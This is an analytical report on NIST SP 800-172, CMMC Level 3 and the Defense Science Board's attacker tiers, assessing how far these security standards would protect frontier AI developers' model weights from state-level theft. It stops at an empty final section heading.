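# The attackers NIST SP 800-172 assumes, compared with top-tier state operations against AI developers

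## The two NIST standards, who they bind and what AI developers have to protect

NIST Special Publication 800-172 is a set of security requirements that US federal agencies can impose on outside organizations holding sensitive but unclassified government information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes the government's civilian security standards, published it in February 2021 and replaced it with a much longer edition, Revision 3, in May 2026. It supplements an older standard, SP 800-171. NIST wrote SP 800-172 to counter the "advanced persistent threat" (APT), its term for a skilled and well-resourced adversary that keeps coming back. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, have reason to expect such adversaries. Congress has also told the Pentagon to draw on NIST's publications when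 it sets security rules for the AI it buys. It is much less clear that a standard written to protect documents held by contractors would stop the best intelligence services from stealing a model.

### A baseline and an enhanced tier

Both standards protect controlled unclassified information, or CUI. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), the first edition of SP 800-172, defines CUI as unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to safeguard or to restrict in circulation. A 2010 executive order created the CUI program because agencies were marking such information inconsistently and often protecting it badly. A lot of it is stored on contractors' computers, since contractors process security clearances, handle health data and develop satellites and weapons.

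SP 800-171 is the baseline for contractors who hold CUI. The version the Pentagon enforces has 110 requirements. NIST says it did not design them to address the APT.

The enhanced requirements of SP 800-172 add to the baseline and apply only to CUI associated with a critical program or a high value asset. Each agency defines "critical program" for itself. The Department of Defense uses the term for a program that significantly increases military capability and mission effectiveness, or that extends the useful life of an essential system. A high value asset is, roughly, federal information or a federal system so important that its loss or corruption would seriously damage an agency's work. NIST refers readers to a 2018 memorandum from the White House budget office for the exact definition. Because the requirements depend on the program or asset rather than the type of information, an engineering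 drawing for a new missile may need more than the baseline required for a similar drawing of an ordinary truck. The APT is more likely to target the missile drawing.

### How the enhanced requirements reach a company

An enhanced requirement binds a company only when a federal agency writes it into a contract, grant or other agreement. The agency decides which programs and assets are critical and which requirements to select, and NIST does not expect any agency to select them all. The new edition, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), keeps both conditions.

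A company can further narrow what the enhanced requirements cover by moving the relevant CUI onto machines isolated from the rest of its network. The requirements then apply only to those machines and to anything that protects them or offers a direct path of attack to them. This is sensible for a manufacturer with one sensitive contract among fifty, and NIST recommends it as a way to avoid paying for security that the other forty-nine do not need.

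Many of the requirements also contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. For example, the 2021 text requires a security operations center that operates for an "organization-defined time period" and penetration tests at an "organization-defined frequency". Under that edition, the agency fills in the blanks, preferably after talking to the contractor. The September 2025 draft of Revision 3, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025), adds that the contractor must set its own value where no agency has set one. Two companies can therefore comply with the same requirement and have quite different defenses. To understand a claim that a company "meets SP 800-172", a reader needs to know which requirements it meets and what values fill the blanks.

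### What CMMC Level 3 enforces

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's certification scheme for its contractors, is the one large program that makes the enhanced requirements enforceable. Level 2 consists of the 110 baseline requirements. Level 3, the highest, adds a selection from SP 800-172, and the Pentagon's own assessors check compliance.

The 2021 edition contains 35 enhanced requirements in ten of its fourteen subject families. The other four, including physical protection, have none. According to eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the online text of the regulation, 32 CFR Part 170, Level 3 enforces 24 of the 35. For those 24, the Pentagon specified the details that NIST had left open. The security operations center must run around the clock, though staff may be remote or on call, the incident response team must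 be able to deploy within 24 hours, and penetration tests must happen at least once a year.

Comparing the two lists leaves eleven requirements that Level 3 omits:

| Number in the 2021 edition | What the contractor would have to do |
|---|---|
| 3.1.1e | Require two authorized people to approve critical or sensitive operations (dual authorization) |
| 3.5.2e | Automate the creation, protection and rotation of passwords on systems that cannot support stronger login methods |
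| 3.9.1e | Put staff through enhanced screening and periodically reassess their positions and access |
| 3.13.1e | Vary chosen system components, so that malicious code cannot spread through identical ones |
| 3.13.2e | Change systems in ways that make operations less predictable to an attacker |
| 3.13.3e | Confuse and mislead intruders, for example with decoys or false data |
| 3.13.5e | Move chosen functions or resources from place to place at set intervals |
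| 3.14.2e | Monitor systems continuously for anomalous or suspicious behavior |
| 3.14.4e | Rebuild chosen systems at set intervals from a known, trusted state |
| 3.14.5e | Review stored data and remove CUI that nobody needs any longer |
| 3.14.7e | Verify the correctness of critical software, firmware and hardware |

The omitted requirements include dual authorization and enhanced personnel screening, the two that a reader worried about spies among the staff would look for first. A Level 3 contractor must still hold Level 2, whose baseline includes ordinary staff screening and system monitoring. Level 3 also keeps a requirement to protect systems when damaging information about an employee comes to light.

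The requirements that Level 3 omits also follow a pattern. NIST labels every enhanced requirement with the strategy or strategies it serves. "Penetration-resistant architecture" limits an intruder's chances of getting in and staying in. "Damage-limiting operations" detect and contain a successful intrusion. "Cyber resiliency" lets an organization keep working despite an attack and recover afterwards. Five of the 35 requirements serve resiliency alone: diversity, unpredictability, deception, relocation and continuous monitoring for anomalies. Level 3 omits all five, but keeps two that serve both resiliency and penetration resistance: isolation and a trusted repository of approved components. SP 800-172 advises agencies to balance their selection across the strategies because it assumes that the APT will sometimes get past the outer defenses. The Pentagon's selection mostly aims to keep intruders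 out and catch them, and little of it would hinder one who is already inside and undetected.

Contractors do not yet generally have to meet even this selection to win contracts. The regulation phases CMMC in over several years. The Pentagon may ask for Level 3 in Phase 2 and intends to require it for all applicable contracts in Phase 3, which starts a year after Phase 2. Phase 2 was due to start on 10 November 2026, but SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reported that the department suspended it at the end of August pending a review. Phase 3 therefore has no start date while the suspension lasts. In September, Harper (2026) wrote in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that officials expected contractors' comments to shape the changes.

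### Revision 3

NIST released the final Revision 3 of SP 800-172 on 13 May 2026. It skipped the numbers 1 and 2 so that the new edition would match Revision 3 of the baseline, which NIST (2024) had approved two years earlier. A public draft came out in September 2025, and Ross and Pillitteri took comments until mid-January 2026.

The new edition is far larger. An alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), counts 80 requirements added, 12 withdrawn and 12 significantly changed. The firm gives no total, but if its counts start from the 35 requirements in the 2021 edition, the new one has about 103. Much of the new material concerns suppliers and purchasing, and other additions cover access control, network segmentation, asset management and threat detection. The number of requirement families rises from 14 to 17,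 with new ones for planning, system and services acquisition, and supply chain risk. In the draft, Ross and Pillitteri explained that they had based additions on recent threat intelligence, data from real attacks, and a wider aim of protecting information against alteration and loss of access as well as disclosure.

None of this changes CMMC for now, because the regulation names the February 2021 edition and the Pentagon plans further rulemaking before it adopts the new one. A defense contractor could therefore hold the Pentagon's highest certificate while meeting 24 requirements from a catalogue that has since roughly tripled in size. Other agencies can already put requirements from Revision 3 into individual contracts, and the Wiley Rein alert advises contractors to prepare for that.

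### What this means for an AI developer

No AI developer has to apply SP 800-172 to its models unless a contract requires it. A model that a company trained with its own money, for its own customers, is not ordinarily CUI, however valuable it is. If the company takes on defense work that involves CUI from a critical program, the enhanced requirements can apply to the machines that hold that CUI, and the company may then isolate those machines so that the requirements don't cover the model. NIST allows any organization to adopt the standard voluntarily.

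Congress has started to change this for AI that the Pentagon buys. Section 1513 of the defense policy act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for these systems. According to AGORA's archived copy of the section, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must draw on NIST's 800 series as far as feasible and extend existing programs such as CMMC. It must give priority to the most capable AI systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which include the government's classified networks. NIST's standards for contractors aim for a lower level of protection.

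The law, however, covers only AI that the Department of Defense acquires, and it applies to developers through their contracts, as SP 800-172 does. Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's reading of the section, notes that Congress set no deadline for the framework, only a progress report due in June 2026. It adds that CMMC itself began with a similar provision in the act for fiscal year 2020 and was not finalized until the autumn of 2025. Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) describes a further proposal, from October 2026, that would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance.

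### Weights and insights

The asset that most needs protecting is the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Adjusting these numbers during training takes enormous amounts of computing power, but the result is stored in a set of files, and anyone who copies the files and has suitable chips can run the model. Section 1513 explicitly lists weights among the things the Pentagon's framework must cover, along with source code, data and the "details of any methods and algorithms" behind a system. People in the field often call that last item algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to build and train a good model, including which design and mix of data work and which expensive experiments failed.

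A state that steals weights gets a finished model without paying to train it. It can run the copy on its own machines, where the developer can't monitor requests or cut off access. It can retrain the copy to stop refusing dangerous requests. It can also search the copy for weaknesses and exploit them in the original, which other people still rely on. But the state still needs chips to run the model, and the copy will become dated once the developer releases a better one. Stolen insights are of little use without researchers and computing power, but a state that has both can apply them to its next model and later ones. They are also small enough for an engineer to memorize and take elsewhere.

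Requirement 3.14.5e calls for a contractor to delete the CUI it no longer needs and move offline whatever it must keep but is not using. A developer cannot take offline the weights of a model it is selling. The servers that answer customers must hold them in memory day and night, often in several data centers, some of which may belong to another company, and researchers need access to test the model and train it further. A thief who takes a tenth of a contractor's archive has a tenth of the documents, many of them useful on their own, whereas a tenth of a model's weights is worth very little without the rest. This gives the defender an advantage, because the full set is large and takes time to move. SP 800-172 lists large file transfers among the signs that a monitoring team should look for, but it does so under 3.14.2e, one of the eleven requirements that CMMC Level 3 omits. A developer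 that discovers the theft afterwards cannot disable the stolen copy the way it could disable a stolen password by changing it.

Whether either NIST tier would protect such a file depends on who is trying to take it and which attacker the tier assumes. NIST designed only the enhanced tier to withstand the APT, so we also need to know how strong an APT NIST had in mind.

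## How SP 800-172 defines its attacker

Neither the 2021 edition of SP 800-172 nor the September 2025 draft of Revision 3 gives a figure for the strength of the APT. NIST describes the attacker in a single paragraph. Readers have to use that paragraph, one footnote and the design of the requirements to infer whether NIST had in mind a criminal gang or the best-funded intelligence service in the world.

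### What the definition contains

SP 800-172 defines an advanced persistent threat (APT) as an adversary, or a group of them, with the expertise and resources to create its own opportunities. An ordinary criminal may scan the internet for companies that have left a known flaw unrepaired, and move on from any that are well defended. An APT has already chosen its target and will find or make a way in.

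The attacker can use several routes, of which NIST names three: cyber, physical and deception. The definition therefore covers somebody who breaks in over the internet from abroad, somebody who walks into an office and plugs a device into a computer, and somebody who tricks an employee into giving up a password.

The attacker wants a foothold in the target's systems to steal information, to undermine or delay an important part of the organization's work, or to be in position to do either later. Stealing a model's weights would be an example of the first goal, and hiding in a data center's network for two years in case of war would be an example of the last.

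An APT is "persistent" in that it pursues its aims repeatedly over a long period, adapts when defenders respond and is determined to maintain whatever level of contact with the target is needed for the operation.

The definition describes the attacker's behavior in much more detail than its strength. It includes no budget, headcount, scale or list of required techniques. Expertise and resources are sufficient if they create an opportunity, which depends on the target. A handful of competent hackers might qualify against a badly defended contractor, but it might take a state to qualify against a well-defended one. A ransomware gang that spends six months working its way into one manufacturer arguably meets every part of the definition.

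When NIST publicized the 2021 edition under a headline about "state-sponsored hackers", it equated the APT with the highly skilled teams that nations employ to attack other countries. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*, likewise associates APTs with states such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The definition itself doesn't mention states, and those four differ a good deal in what their services can do.

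In both texts, NIST also says it offers no guidance on the specific types of threat or attack scenario that would justify using the requirements. It leaves that judgment to the agencies that impose them.

### How the wording changed

Ross and colleagues credit SP 800-172's definition of the adversary to SP 800-39, a 2011 guide to managing security risk written by a joint task force of NIST, the Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. SP 800-39 describes an adversary with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources". The main text of the 2021 edition of SP 800-172 describes one with "the expertise and resources" it needs, and the stronger phrase appears in a footnote. NIST used the stronger phrase when it announced that edition. The 2025 draft, by Ross and Pillitteri, again has the weaker wording in the introduction and the older definition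 in the glossary. The Wiley Rein alert quotes "expertise and resources" from the final text of May 2026, so the weaker wording seems to have survived.

The other changes are small and wouldn't help a company decide how much security to buy. The older definition has the attacker "establishing and extending footholds", the 2021 main text mentions only establishing one, and the draft restores the extension. This is an improvement, because the first machine an intruder reaches rarely holds what they came for. Ross and Pillitteri also added that the APT tries to avoid detection, and they changed "extremely dangerous" to "dangerous" in describing the threat to US interests. They don't explain these edits, and the edits alone don't show that they reassessed the threat.

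### The NSA's list of attacker actions

In the more informative footnote, Ross and colleagues write that they developed the requirements to help address the threats described in the technical cyber threat framework (NTCTF) of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. NSA (2018) published the second version as a common vocabulary for analysts to describe what an intruder is doing. The framework divides an operation into stages, from the attacker's planning, through preparation and first contact with the target, to presence on the target's systems and the final effect. It lists and defines actions under each stage.

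Many of these actions go well beyond hacking over the internet, and several involve the supply chain. An attacker can plant compromised software, hardware or firmware with suppliers, and can ally with people, groups or governments who will help. An attacker can also add malicious components to trusted items on their way to the target network, which would include intercepting equipment in transit (interdiction).

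The physical actions include obtaining premises close to the target, plugging in removable media or an unauthorized network device, and recording sound or video in the target's workspace. Malware on removable media can reach machines that have no network connection. Another physical action is collecting "crosstalk", the unintended effect that a signal on one circuit has on another circuit with no physical connection to it.

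The framework covers insiders in less detail. NSA notes that an insider can deliver malicious code, and lists an action called "leverage authorized user", in which an authorized user does something that enables code to be installed and run. This definition doesn't distinguish an engineer who took a bribe from one who was tricked. It also doesn't fit an employee who installs nothing and copies files they are allowed to open for their job.

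The list also includes defeating encryption, exploiting flaws in firmware, and launching zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. The 2021 edition therefore describes an attacker who can do most of what a leading intelligence service can do.

However, a vocabulary of actions does not rank attackers. "Launch zero-day exploit" is one entry, whether the attacker has a single exploit or a hundred. Renting an office across the street from the target belongs to the same stage as collecting information from public websites. The footnote's claim is also weak, since a requirement can "help address" a threat without stopping it. The 2021 edition has tables tracing each requirement to the NIST controls it came from, but none tracing it to the NSA actions it is supposed to counter.

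Some of those actions have no enhanced requirement in the family where a reader would expect one. SP 800-172 (Ross et al., 2021) has no enhanced requirements for audit and accountability, maintenance, media protection or physical protection, so contractors have only the baseline requirements in these areas. The draft of Revision 3 adds eleven requirements across all four families, including two in physical protection. It also drops the NSA framework from its references, which makes it harder to work out which attacks NIST had in mind.

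### From the attacker to the requirements

NIST calls its approach "threat-centric", but it derived the requirements from SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal systems, rather than writing them from scratch by studying attackers. Of the 102 requirements in the summary table of the Revision 3 draft, 54 are labelled as strengthening a requirement already in SP 800-171 and 31 as having no particular counterpart there. The remaining 17 come from the catalogue's "moderate" set, the controls for systems whose compromise would do serious but not catastrophic harm, and had been left out of SP 800-171. They include checking the information that users enter into a system and handling error messages safely. These are sensible precautions against any attacker, so their presence in the enhanced tier reveals very little about how strong an attacker SP 800-172 assumes.

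SP 800-172 assumes that some attacks will succeed, so it combines penetration-resistant architecture with damage-limiting operations and cyber resiliency. The damage-limiting operations should reduce the effects even of undetected compromises. Resiliency is more useful for keeping a service running than for protecting a secret, since restoring an AI developer's systems after a theft does not undo the loss of its model weights.

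NIST also labels each requirement with the effects it should have on the adversary. There are five broad effects, which come from NIST's guide to cyber-resilient systems, and each has narrower ones under it. Ross and Pillitteri give examples of all of them:

| Intended effect | Narrower effects | An example from the 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Deter, divert, deceive | Plant false information about future security purchases, so that the attacker writes malware to beat protections that don't exist |
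| Preclude | Expunge, preempt, negate | Replace critical software with a known good copy at random intervals, which deletes any malware hidden in it |
| Impede | Contain, degrade, delay, exert | Fill a data store with valid but useless information, so that the attacker has to copy and analyze more |
| Limit | Shorten, reduce | Restore corrupted resources from older copies that the attacker did not touch |
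| Expose | Detect, scrutinize, reveal | Keep moving sensors among the points where data leaves the network |

Ross and Pillitteri warn against assuming that any of these effects is complete. Several of them also work only by making an attack take more effort or money. Under "exert", for example, one expected result is that the adversary gives up because the job needs more effort than planned, and another is that the adversary succeeds on schedule by spending more. Which of these happens depends on how much the attacker can and will spend. A gang that wants a return on its investment will often give up, while an intelligence service with orders to obtain one particular file may just spend the money.

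A third expected result under "exert" is that the adversary has to use techniques it was saving for more valuable targets. That is a real disadvantage for an intelligence service attacking a medium-sized parts supplier, but if the target is a frontier AI model, there may be no more valuable target to save them for.

The draft's example of deterrence has a similar weakness. In it, the defender spreads disinformation to suggest that it can detect more than it can and that it is willing to launch major counterstrikes. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to believe that a private company would launch them.

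The final Revision 3 keeps the strategies and effects, and NIST lists new mappings to them among the revision's main changes. An agency can use the mappings to choose a varied set of requirements, but not to judge whether the set is strong enough, because the size of each effect depends on the adversary.

### Requirement 3.11.5e

SP 800-172 uses requirement 3.11.5e to show how an enhanced requirement is laid out. The requirement also illustrates how the attacker's strength enters the standard. A contractor must assess, as often as the agency specifies, whether its security measures are effective against the risks it anticipates, "based on current and accumulated threat intelligence". NIST uses "threat intelligence" to mean threat information that has been analyzed and put into context to inform decisions. It assigns the requirement to damage-limiting operations and labels its effect "expose",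 or more specifically "scrutinize".

Suppose an agency puts this requirement into two contracts and writes "once a year" in the blank. The first company subscribes to a commercial service that mostly covers criminal malware. Every year it checks that its defenses would stop that malware and records the result. The second company has had a government briefing about a foreign service that alters network equipment before delivery. It finds that it would never notice such a change, so it starts inspecting the equipment it buys.

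Both companies comply with the same requirement at the same interval, but they are preparing for different attackers because they have different information. If the agency had written "once a month", the first company would check twelve times as often, but against the same criminals. The contract sets only the interval, so the strength of the attacker a company prepares for depends on its intelligence, and a private company may have trouble learning about the methods that the best services take most care to hide.

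The draft of Revision 3 withdraws 3.11.5e, although other requirements in it still rely on threat intelligence. Ross and Pillitteri replace it as the model example with a requirement for decoys, which are components that exist to attract attacks so that the defender can detect, deflect and analyze them. The decoy requirement has no blanks and doesn't refer to intelligence, so it doesn't depend on the attacker's strength. A fake server would meet the wording even if it would fool only a careless amateur.

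### Two graded scales

NIST could have used the graded scale for rating an adversary's capability in SP 800-30, its guide to risk assessment. SP 800-172 refers readers to that guide for help with threat assessments in its discussion of requirement 3.11.5e. But the requirement does not oblige a contractor to use the scale, and NIST has not specified which rating a contractor should assume.

The other scale comes from two of the authors of the 2021 edition. Deborah Bodeau and Richard Graubart work at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. Bodeau and Graubart (2017), in *Cyber Prep 2.0*, set out five classes of attacker and matched each with a strategy for the defender:

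| Class of threat | The attacker | Matching strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber vandalism | Relatively unsophisticated, attacks once or from time to time | Basic hygiene: standard security tools and a protected perimeter |
| Cyber incursion | Sees the organization as a worthwhile target, attacks periodically or continuously | Critical information protection: data protection and a process for responding to incidents |
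| Cyber breach and organizational disruption | Stealthy and moderately resourced, such as professional organized crime, in a sustained campaign | Responsive awareness: a balance of measures to protect, detect and recover |
| Cyber espionage and extensive disruption | Stealthy and well resourced, such as a state or terrorist organization, often operating on a large scale | Architectural resilience: systems that keep working under attack |
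| Cyber-supported strategic disruption | A stealthy, strategic adversary such as a state, which combines cyber, supply chain and physical attacks for geopolitical advantage | Pervasive agility: adaptable systems, with security built into strategic planning |

NIST's definition of the APT overlaps with at least three of these classes. Organized criminals who run a long campaign against one company have expertise, resources and persistence, and they adapt. A state engaged in ordinary cyber espionage does too, to a greater degree. The definition's mention of physical attack best fits the highest class, where Bodeau and Graubart put attackers who combine different kinds of operation. In their scheme, an organization facing the criminals needs a quite different strategy from one facing the strategic state, but SP 800-172 treats both attackers as the same "APT".

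Bodeau and Graubart had considered a simpler division into conventional and advanced adversaries. They judged it a useful first step but too general to determine an organization's strategy for managing risk. NIST's two standards are divided in nearly the same way, with SP 800-171 for everyone and SP 800-172 to defend against the APT. They also complained that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the risk management approach in SP 800-39 call on organizations to match their strategy to the threat without explaining how. SP 800-172, which they later co-wrote, doesn't explain how either.

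Their own method starts by asking what sector an organization works in, how much that sector depends on it, what its information is worth and whom it serves. They note that information can be worth more to an adversary than to its owner. They also suggest that leaders imagine a news story, tomorrow or six months from now, reporting that a given class of attacker has targeted their organization, and ask themselves how surprised they would be. The test is rough, but a company has to name an attacker to use it, which complying with SP 800-172 does not require.

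### Whether to grade the threat

There is a reasonable case for NIST's approach. An agency knows what its information is worth and often who has tried to steal it before, and some of that knowledge is classified. It can require stronger protection for a new missile than for a ground antenna. A grade fixed in a public standard might also go out of date as criminals acquire techniques that only a few states have now. Many good practices, such as dividing a network into separate parts, are worthwhile whoever the attacker is.

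Bodeau and Graubart's work also gives this case some support. They were emphatic that *Cyber Prep* was not a compliance scheme, and they expected organizations to choose among its goals according to their size, their legal constraints and the threats that worried them most. Their use of five classes doesn't imply that they would have wanted a certificate stating an organization's class.

But the case depends on someone tailoring the requirements. For CMMC Level 3, the Pentagon selected one set of requirements and filled in the blanks once for every contractor at that level. A company that makes parts for a minor program can therefore have the same list as one that designs a new weapon, even if they face very different adversaries.

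An AI developer that adopts SP 800-172 voluntarily has even less to guide it, because no agency selects the requirements or fills in the blanks. The company does both itself and can make choices that fit the defenses it already has. It can then accurately tell customers that it follows the US government's requirements for countering the advanced persistent threat. Customers who take that threat to mean the Chinese or Russian intelligence services will think the company has claimed much more than it has.

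SP 800-172 is a catalogue for well-informed agencies, so it can defensibly leave the threat ungraded. But this makes it a poor measure for a company working alone, which has to decide how strong an attacker it wants to stop before it can choose requirements sensibly. The company will have to find a scale of attacker strength elsewhere.

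## The Defense Science Board's six tiers of attacker

*Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by a Defense Science Board task force, sorts attackers into six tiers by skill and resources. The board independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, and its conclusions are not official policy. In May 2011, Deputy Secretary William Lynn asked it how to measure and improve the ability of military systems to keep working under cyber attack. The task force was concerned with weapons, but its tiers give a rough idea of how strong an attacker each part of SP 800-172 could stop.

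### The evidence behind the scale

The task force's 24 members heard more than 50 briefings from the military, intelligence agencies, companies and universities. Their most striking evidence came from the Pentagon's red teams, who attack the department's own systems to test them. Using tools anyone could download, a small red team could quickly disrupt a military exercise so badly that the organizers typically had to restart it without the intrusion. The task force also cited "staggering losses" of weapons design data from the department and its contractors, and a 2008 breach of classified networks that began with an infected flash drive.

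The red teams' results are good evidence that the Pentagon's networks were weak, but less direct evidence about the strongest attackers, because the teams used the methods of weak ones. The task force reasoned that if a few people could do so much damage in a few days with public tools, a well-funded state could do far more. That seems right, but the unclassified case for the top of the scale rests mostly on this reasoning, one declassified Soviet operation, and an account of what an attacker could do with altered chips.

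The task force also looked for a metric that could determine or predict how secure a system is. It found none in industry, universities or government, so its scale rates attackers but not the systems they attack. It proposed a plan for developing such metrics.

### The six tiers

The tiers differ mainly in how attackers get the flaws they exploit. Attackers in Tiers I and II use publicly known flaws, while those in Tiers III and IV can discover new ones. Tiers V and VI cover states that create flaws in otherwise well-protected systems, or that combine hacking with all their other military and intelligence capabilities.

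| Tier | The attacker | Typical activity |
|---|---|---|
| I | Relies on others for the malicious code, the means of delivering it and the plan of attack | Phishing emails from an unknown sender |
| II | Has more experience and can build tools to exploit publicly known flaws | Emails that seem to come from someone the victim knows; theft of business or financial data |
| III | Finds and uses unknown malicious code, and can hide it deep in an operating system | Theft of data from executives and other key staff, for sale to criminals |
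| IV | A well-funded professional team, criminal or state, that discovers new flaws and writes code to exploit them | Flame, a highly complex virus disclosed in 2012 |
| V | A state that influences commercial products during design or manufacture, or alters them in the supply chain | Malicious software or modified hardware planted for later use |
| VI | A state that combines cyber operations with all its other military and intelligence capabilities, and can do so at scale | Bribery, blackmail and close physical or electronic access, alongside hacking |

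The task force also put a nominal figure on the investment an attacker needs to operate at each tier. Tiers V and VI take billions of dollars and years of work. At the low end, attack toolkits for known flaws sold for between $40 and $4,000. The task force thought only a few countries had Tier V and VI capabilities, and it named the United States, China and Russia.

An attacker's tier describes the most it can do, and it will usually operate below that level. The task force expected the strongest states to use the simplest method that works, so that they could hide among ordinary attackers and avoid exposing their best techniques. A state may also use a criminal group as a proxy and give it tools from a higher tier than the group could reach alone. An AI developer therefore can't conclude from a clumsy phishing email that the attacker is unskilled.

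### Where NIST's requirements fall on the scale

The Defense Science Board's task force concluded that, in general, an organization can hold off attackers in Tiers I and II if it executes its defenses properly. Against Tiers III and IV, it needs to do more than fix known flaws, such as managing the consequences of a successful attack. The task force judged that nobody can fully defend against Tiers V and VI.

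NIST publishes no mapping between these tiers and its requirements. The following table is the author's inference from the tier definitions and the wording of the requirements, and a specialist could reasonably place some entries differently.

| Requirements | Tiers I–II (known flaws) | Tiers III–IV (newly found flaws) | Tiers V–VI (created flaws, full state means) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-171 baseline | Stop most attacks, if well executed | Slow | Little effect |
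| Isolation | Stop | Slow, sometimes stop | Slow |
| Monitoring | Detect | Often detect | Sometimes detect |
| Integrity checks | Stop or detect altered software | Detect some changes | Miss flaws that the product already contained |
| Supply-chain planning | Little effect | Little effect | Slow |

Much of the baseline is what security staff call hygiene, such as installing patches and training users. A later study, the Defense Science Board's *Cyber Defense Management* (2016), found ample evidence that effective hygiene deflects the vast majority of attacks. But most attackers are in the lower tiers, so a company could deflect 99% of attacks and still have its model stolen in one of the others. Many organizations also don't maintain good hygiene. The Pentagon's red teams, for example, always got into its networks with methods from Tiers I and II.

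Isolation probably helps most against Tiers III and IV. A newly discovered flaw in a web browser is of little use against a machine with no internet connection. But isolation can fail even at this level. The flash drive in 2008 carried malicious software into classified networks, and the task force rated that software as Tier IV. A Tier VI service can bribe an engineer who already has access to the isolated machines, and an altered chip may already be inside the machines when the company installs them.

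Monitoring helps because an intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw still has to find and copy the weights, and the security team may notice that activity. It helps less against an employee who copies files they use every day. According to CyberScoop's *New approach needed to IT, says NIST's top cyber scientist*, Ron Ross, SP 800-172's first-named author, told a presidential commission that no amount of anomaly detection can protect infrastructure that is fundamentally insecure.

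SP 800-172 requires contractors to check, for instance with digital signatures, that critical software has not changed since its maker released it. If a Tier V state planted a flaw while the maker was still writing the software, the maker will have signed the flawed version. Requirement 3.14.7e, on verifying that critical components are correct, addresses such flaws more directly, but CMMC Level 3 omits it. The Defense Science Board's task force was also pessimistic about checking whole products, estimating that a full test of a single commercial operating system or complex chip would take years. Operating systems had grown to nearly 50 million lines of code and chips to over 2 billion transistors. A company could still verify a few small components on which the others depend.

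A supply-chain plan can help a company avoid suppliers it has reason to distrust, but it won't reveal an altered part from a supplier everyone trusts. The new supplier material in Revision 3 should help somewhat against Tier V attackers, mainly by giving them fewer opportunities.

The enhanced requirements therefore seem to add the most protection against Tiers III and IV. They can slow a Tier V or VI operation or make it more likely to be discovered, but none of these groups of requirements would reliably stop one.

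Ross may have had a more capable attacker in mind. In NIST's slides *Managing Security Risk In a World of Complex Systems and IT Infrastructures*, he reduced the board's scale to three classes of vulnerability: known, unknown and adversary-created. He wrote "APT" beside the last. If he used the term the same way when he worked on SP 800-172, the attacker it names belongs in Tiers V and VI, where the task force thought defense would fall short. One label on a slide isn't enough to establish what NIST meant, and the definition in SP 800-172 also fits weaker attackers. But Ross clearly shared some of the task force's views. In the slides he calls hygiene necessary but not sufficient, and recommends sorting assets by how critical they are and isolating the most critical. He told Daly (2018), in *Dr. Ron Ross of NIST Discusses New Multi-Dimensional Cyber Protection Strategy*, that it was time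 for a new direction in cyber defense.

### Why the task force turned to deterrence

The task force treated cyber risk as a product of the adversary's intent and capabilities, the system's vulnerabilities, and the consequences of losing the system. It found no credible way to reduce any of these to zero. Removing vulnerabilities is especially inadequate against Tiers V and VI, since these attackers can add new ones. Added flaws are so hard to find that the task force considered the cost prohibitive, and it concluded that "defense-only is a failed strategy". AFCEA's *U.S. Defense Science Board Calls for Segmented Force Cyber Defense* noted that the task force compared the problem to the U-boats of the Second World War, which the Allies contained but did not eliminate.

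The task force proposed deterring the strongest attackers by threatening retaliation, with cyber or conventional weapons where possible and nuclear weapons as the last resort. It argued that this should work because only a few states can operate at Tiers V and VI, those states have a lot to lose, and the United States could be confident of identifying who was behind an attack that threatened its existence.

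For the threat to be credible, some American forces must still work after the attack. Protecting all of them against Tiers V and VI would be unaffordable, so the task force proposed protecting the nuclear forces and a small part of the conventional ones. For example, the military could designate 20 aircraft by tail number from a fleet of hundreds, keep them isolated from the rest, and give them no second mission.

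The task force estimated that protecting these forces would cost over $500 million a year and take three to five years. It estimated that improving the whole department's defenses against low- and mid-tier threats would cost under $50 million a year and take 6 to 18 months. These are rough orders of magnitude, and the second looks optimistic for an organization the size of the Pentagon. Still, the difference shows why the task force wanted the highest protection for so few aircraft.

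### What the board changed in 2017

The Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017) grouped attackers by country instead of using the six tiers. The task force judged that Russia and China would be able to carry out catastrophic attacks on US infrastructure for at least another decade, whatever the United States did to defend itself. It thought the United States could and must deny that ability to Iran and North Korea, which were weaker. It also worried about the many states and groups whose intrusions each do little harm but add up to "death by 1,000 hacks".

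The new task force distinguished two kinds of deterrence. Denial reduces what an attacker can expect to gain, through better defenses and resilience, while cost imposition increases what the attacker can expect to lose, through retaliation or sanctions. The United States would have to rely heavily on cost imposition against Russia and China.

The protected core became a "thin line" of submarines, bombers and cyber weapons, along with the communications and electricity they need. To harden it, the Defense Science Board suggested using diverse suppliers and old-fashioned electromechanical parts, and changing systems faster than an attacker can plan. SP 800-172 offers similar measures for diversity and unpredictability, but CMMC Level 3 leaves them out. The board also recommended that the NSA set up an independent red team to imitate Russia and China, including their use of insiders and supply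 chains. It studied the cyber supply chain separately.

The change most relevant to AI developers concerns theft. The 2017 task force listed theft of intellectual property among the acts the United States should deter. But it called cyber espionage a legitimate activity that the country itself "undertakes extensively", and it exempted espionage from the principle that attackers must always face consequences. Stealing model weights could count as either, depending on whether the state behind the theft wanted to help its companies or its intelligence services. If Washington regarded the theft as ordinary espionage, that state might face little punishment.

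### What a private company can copy

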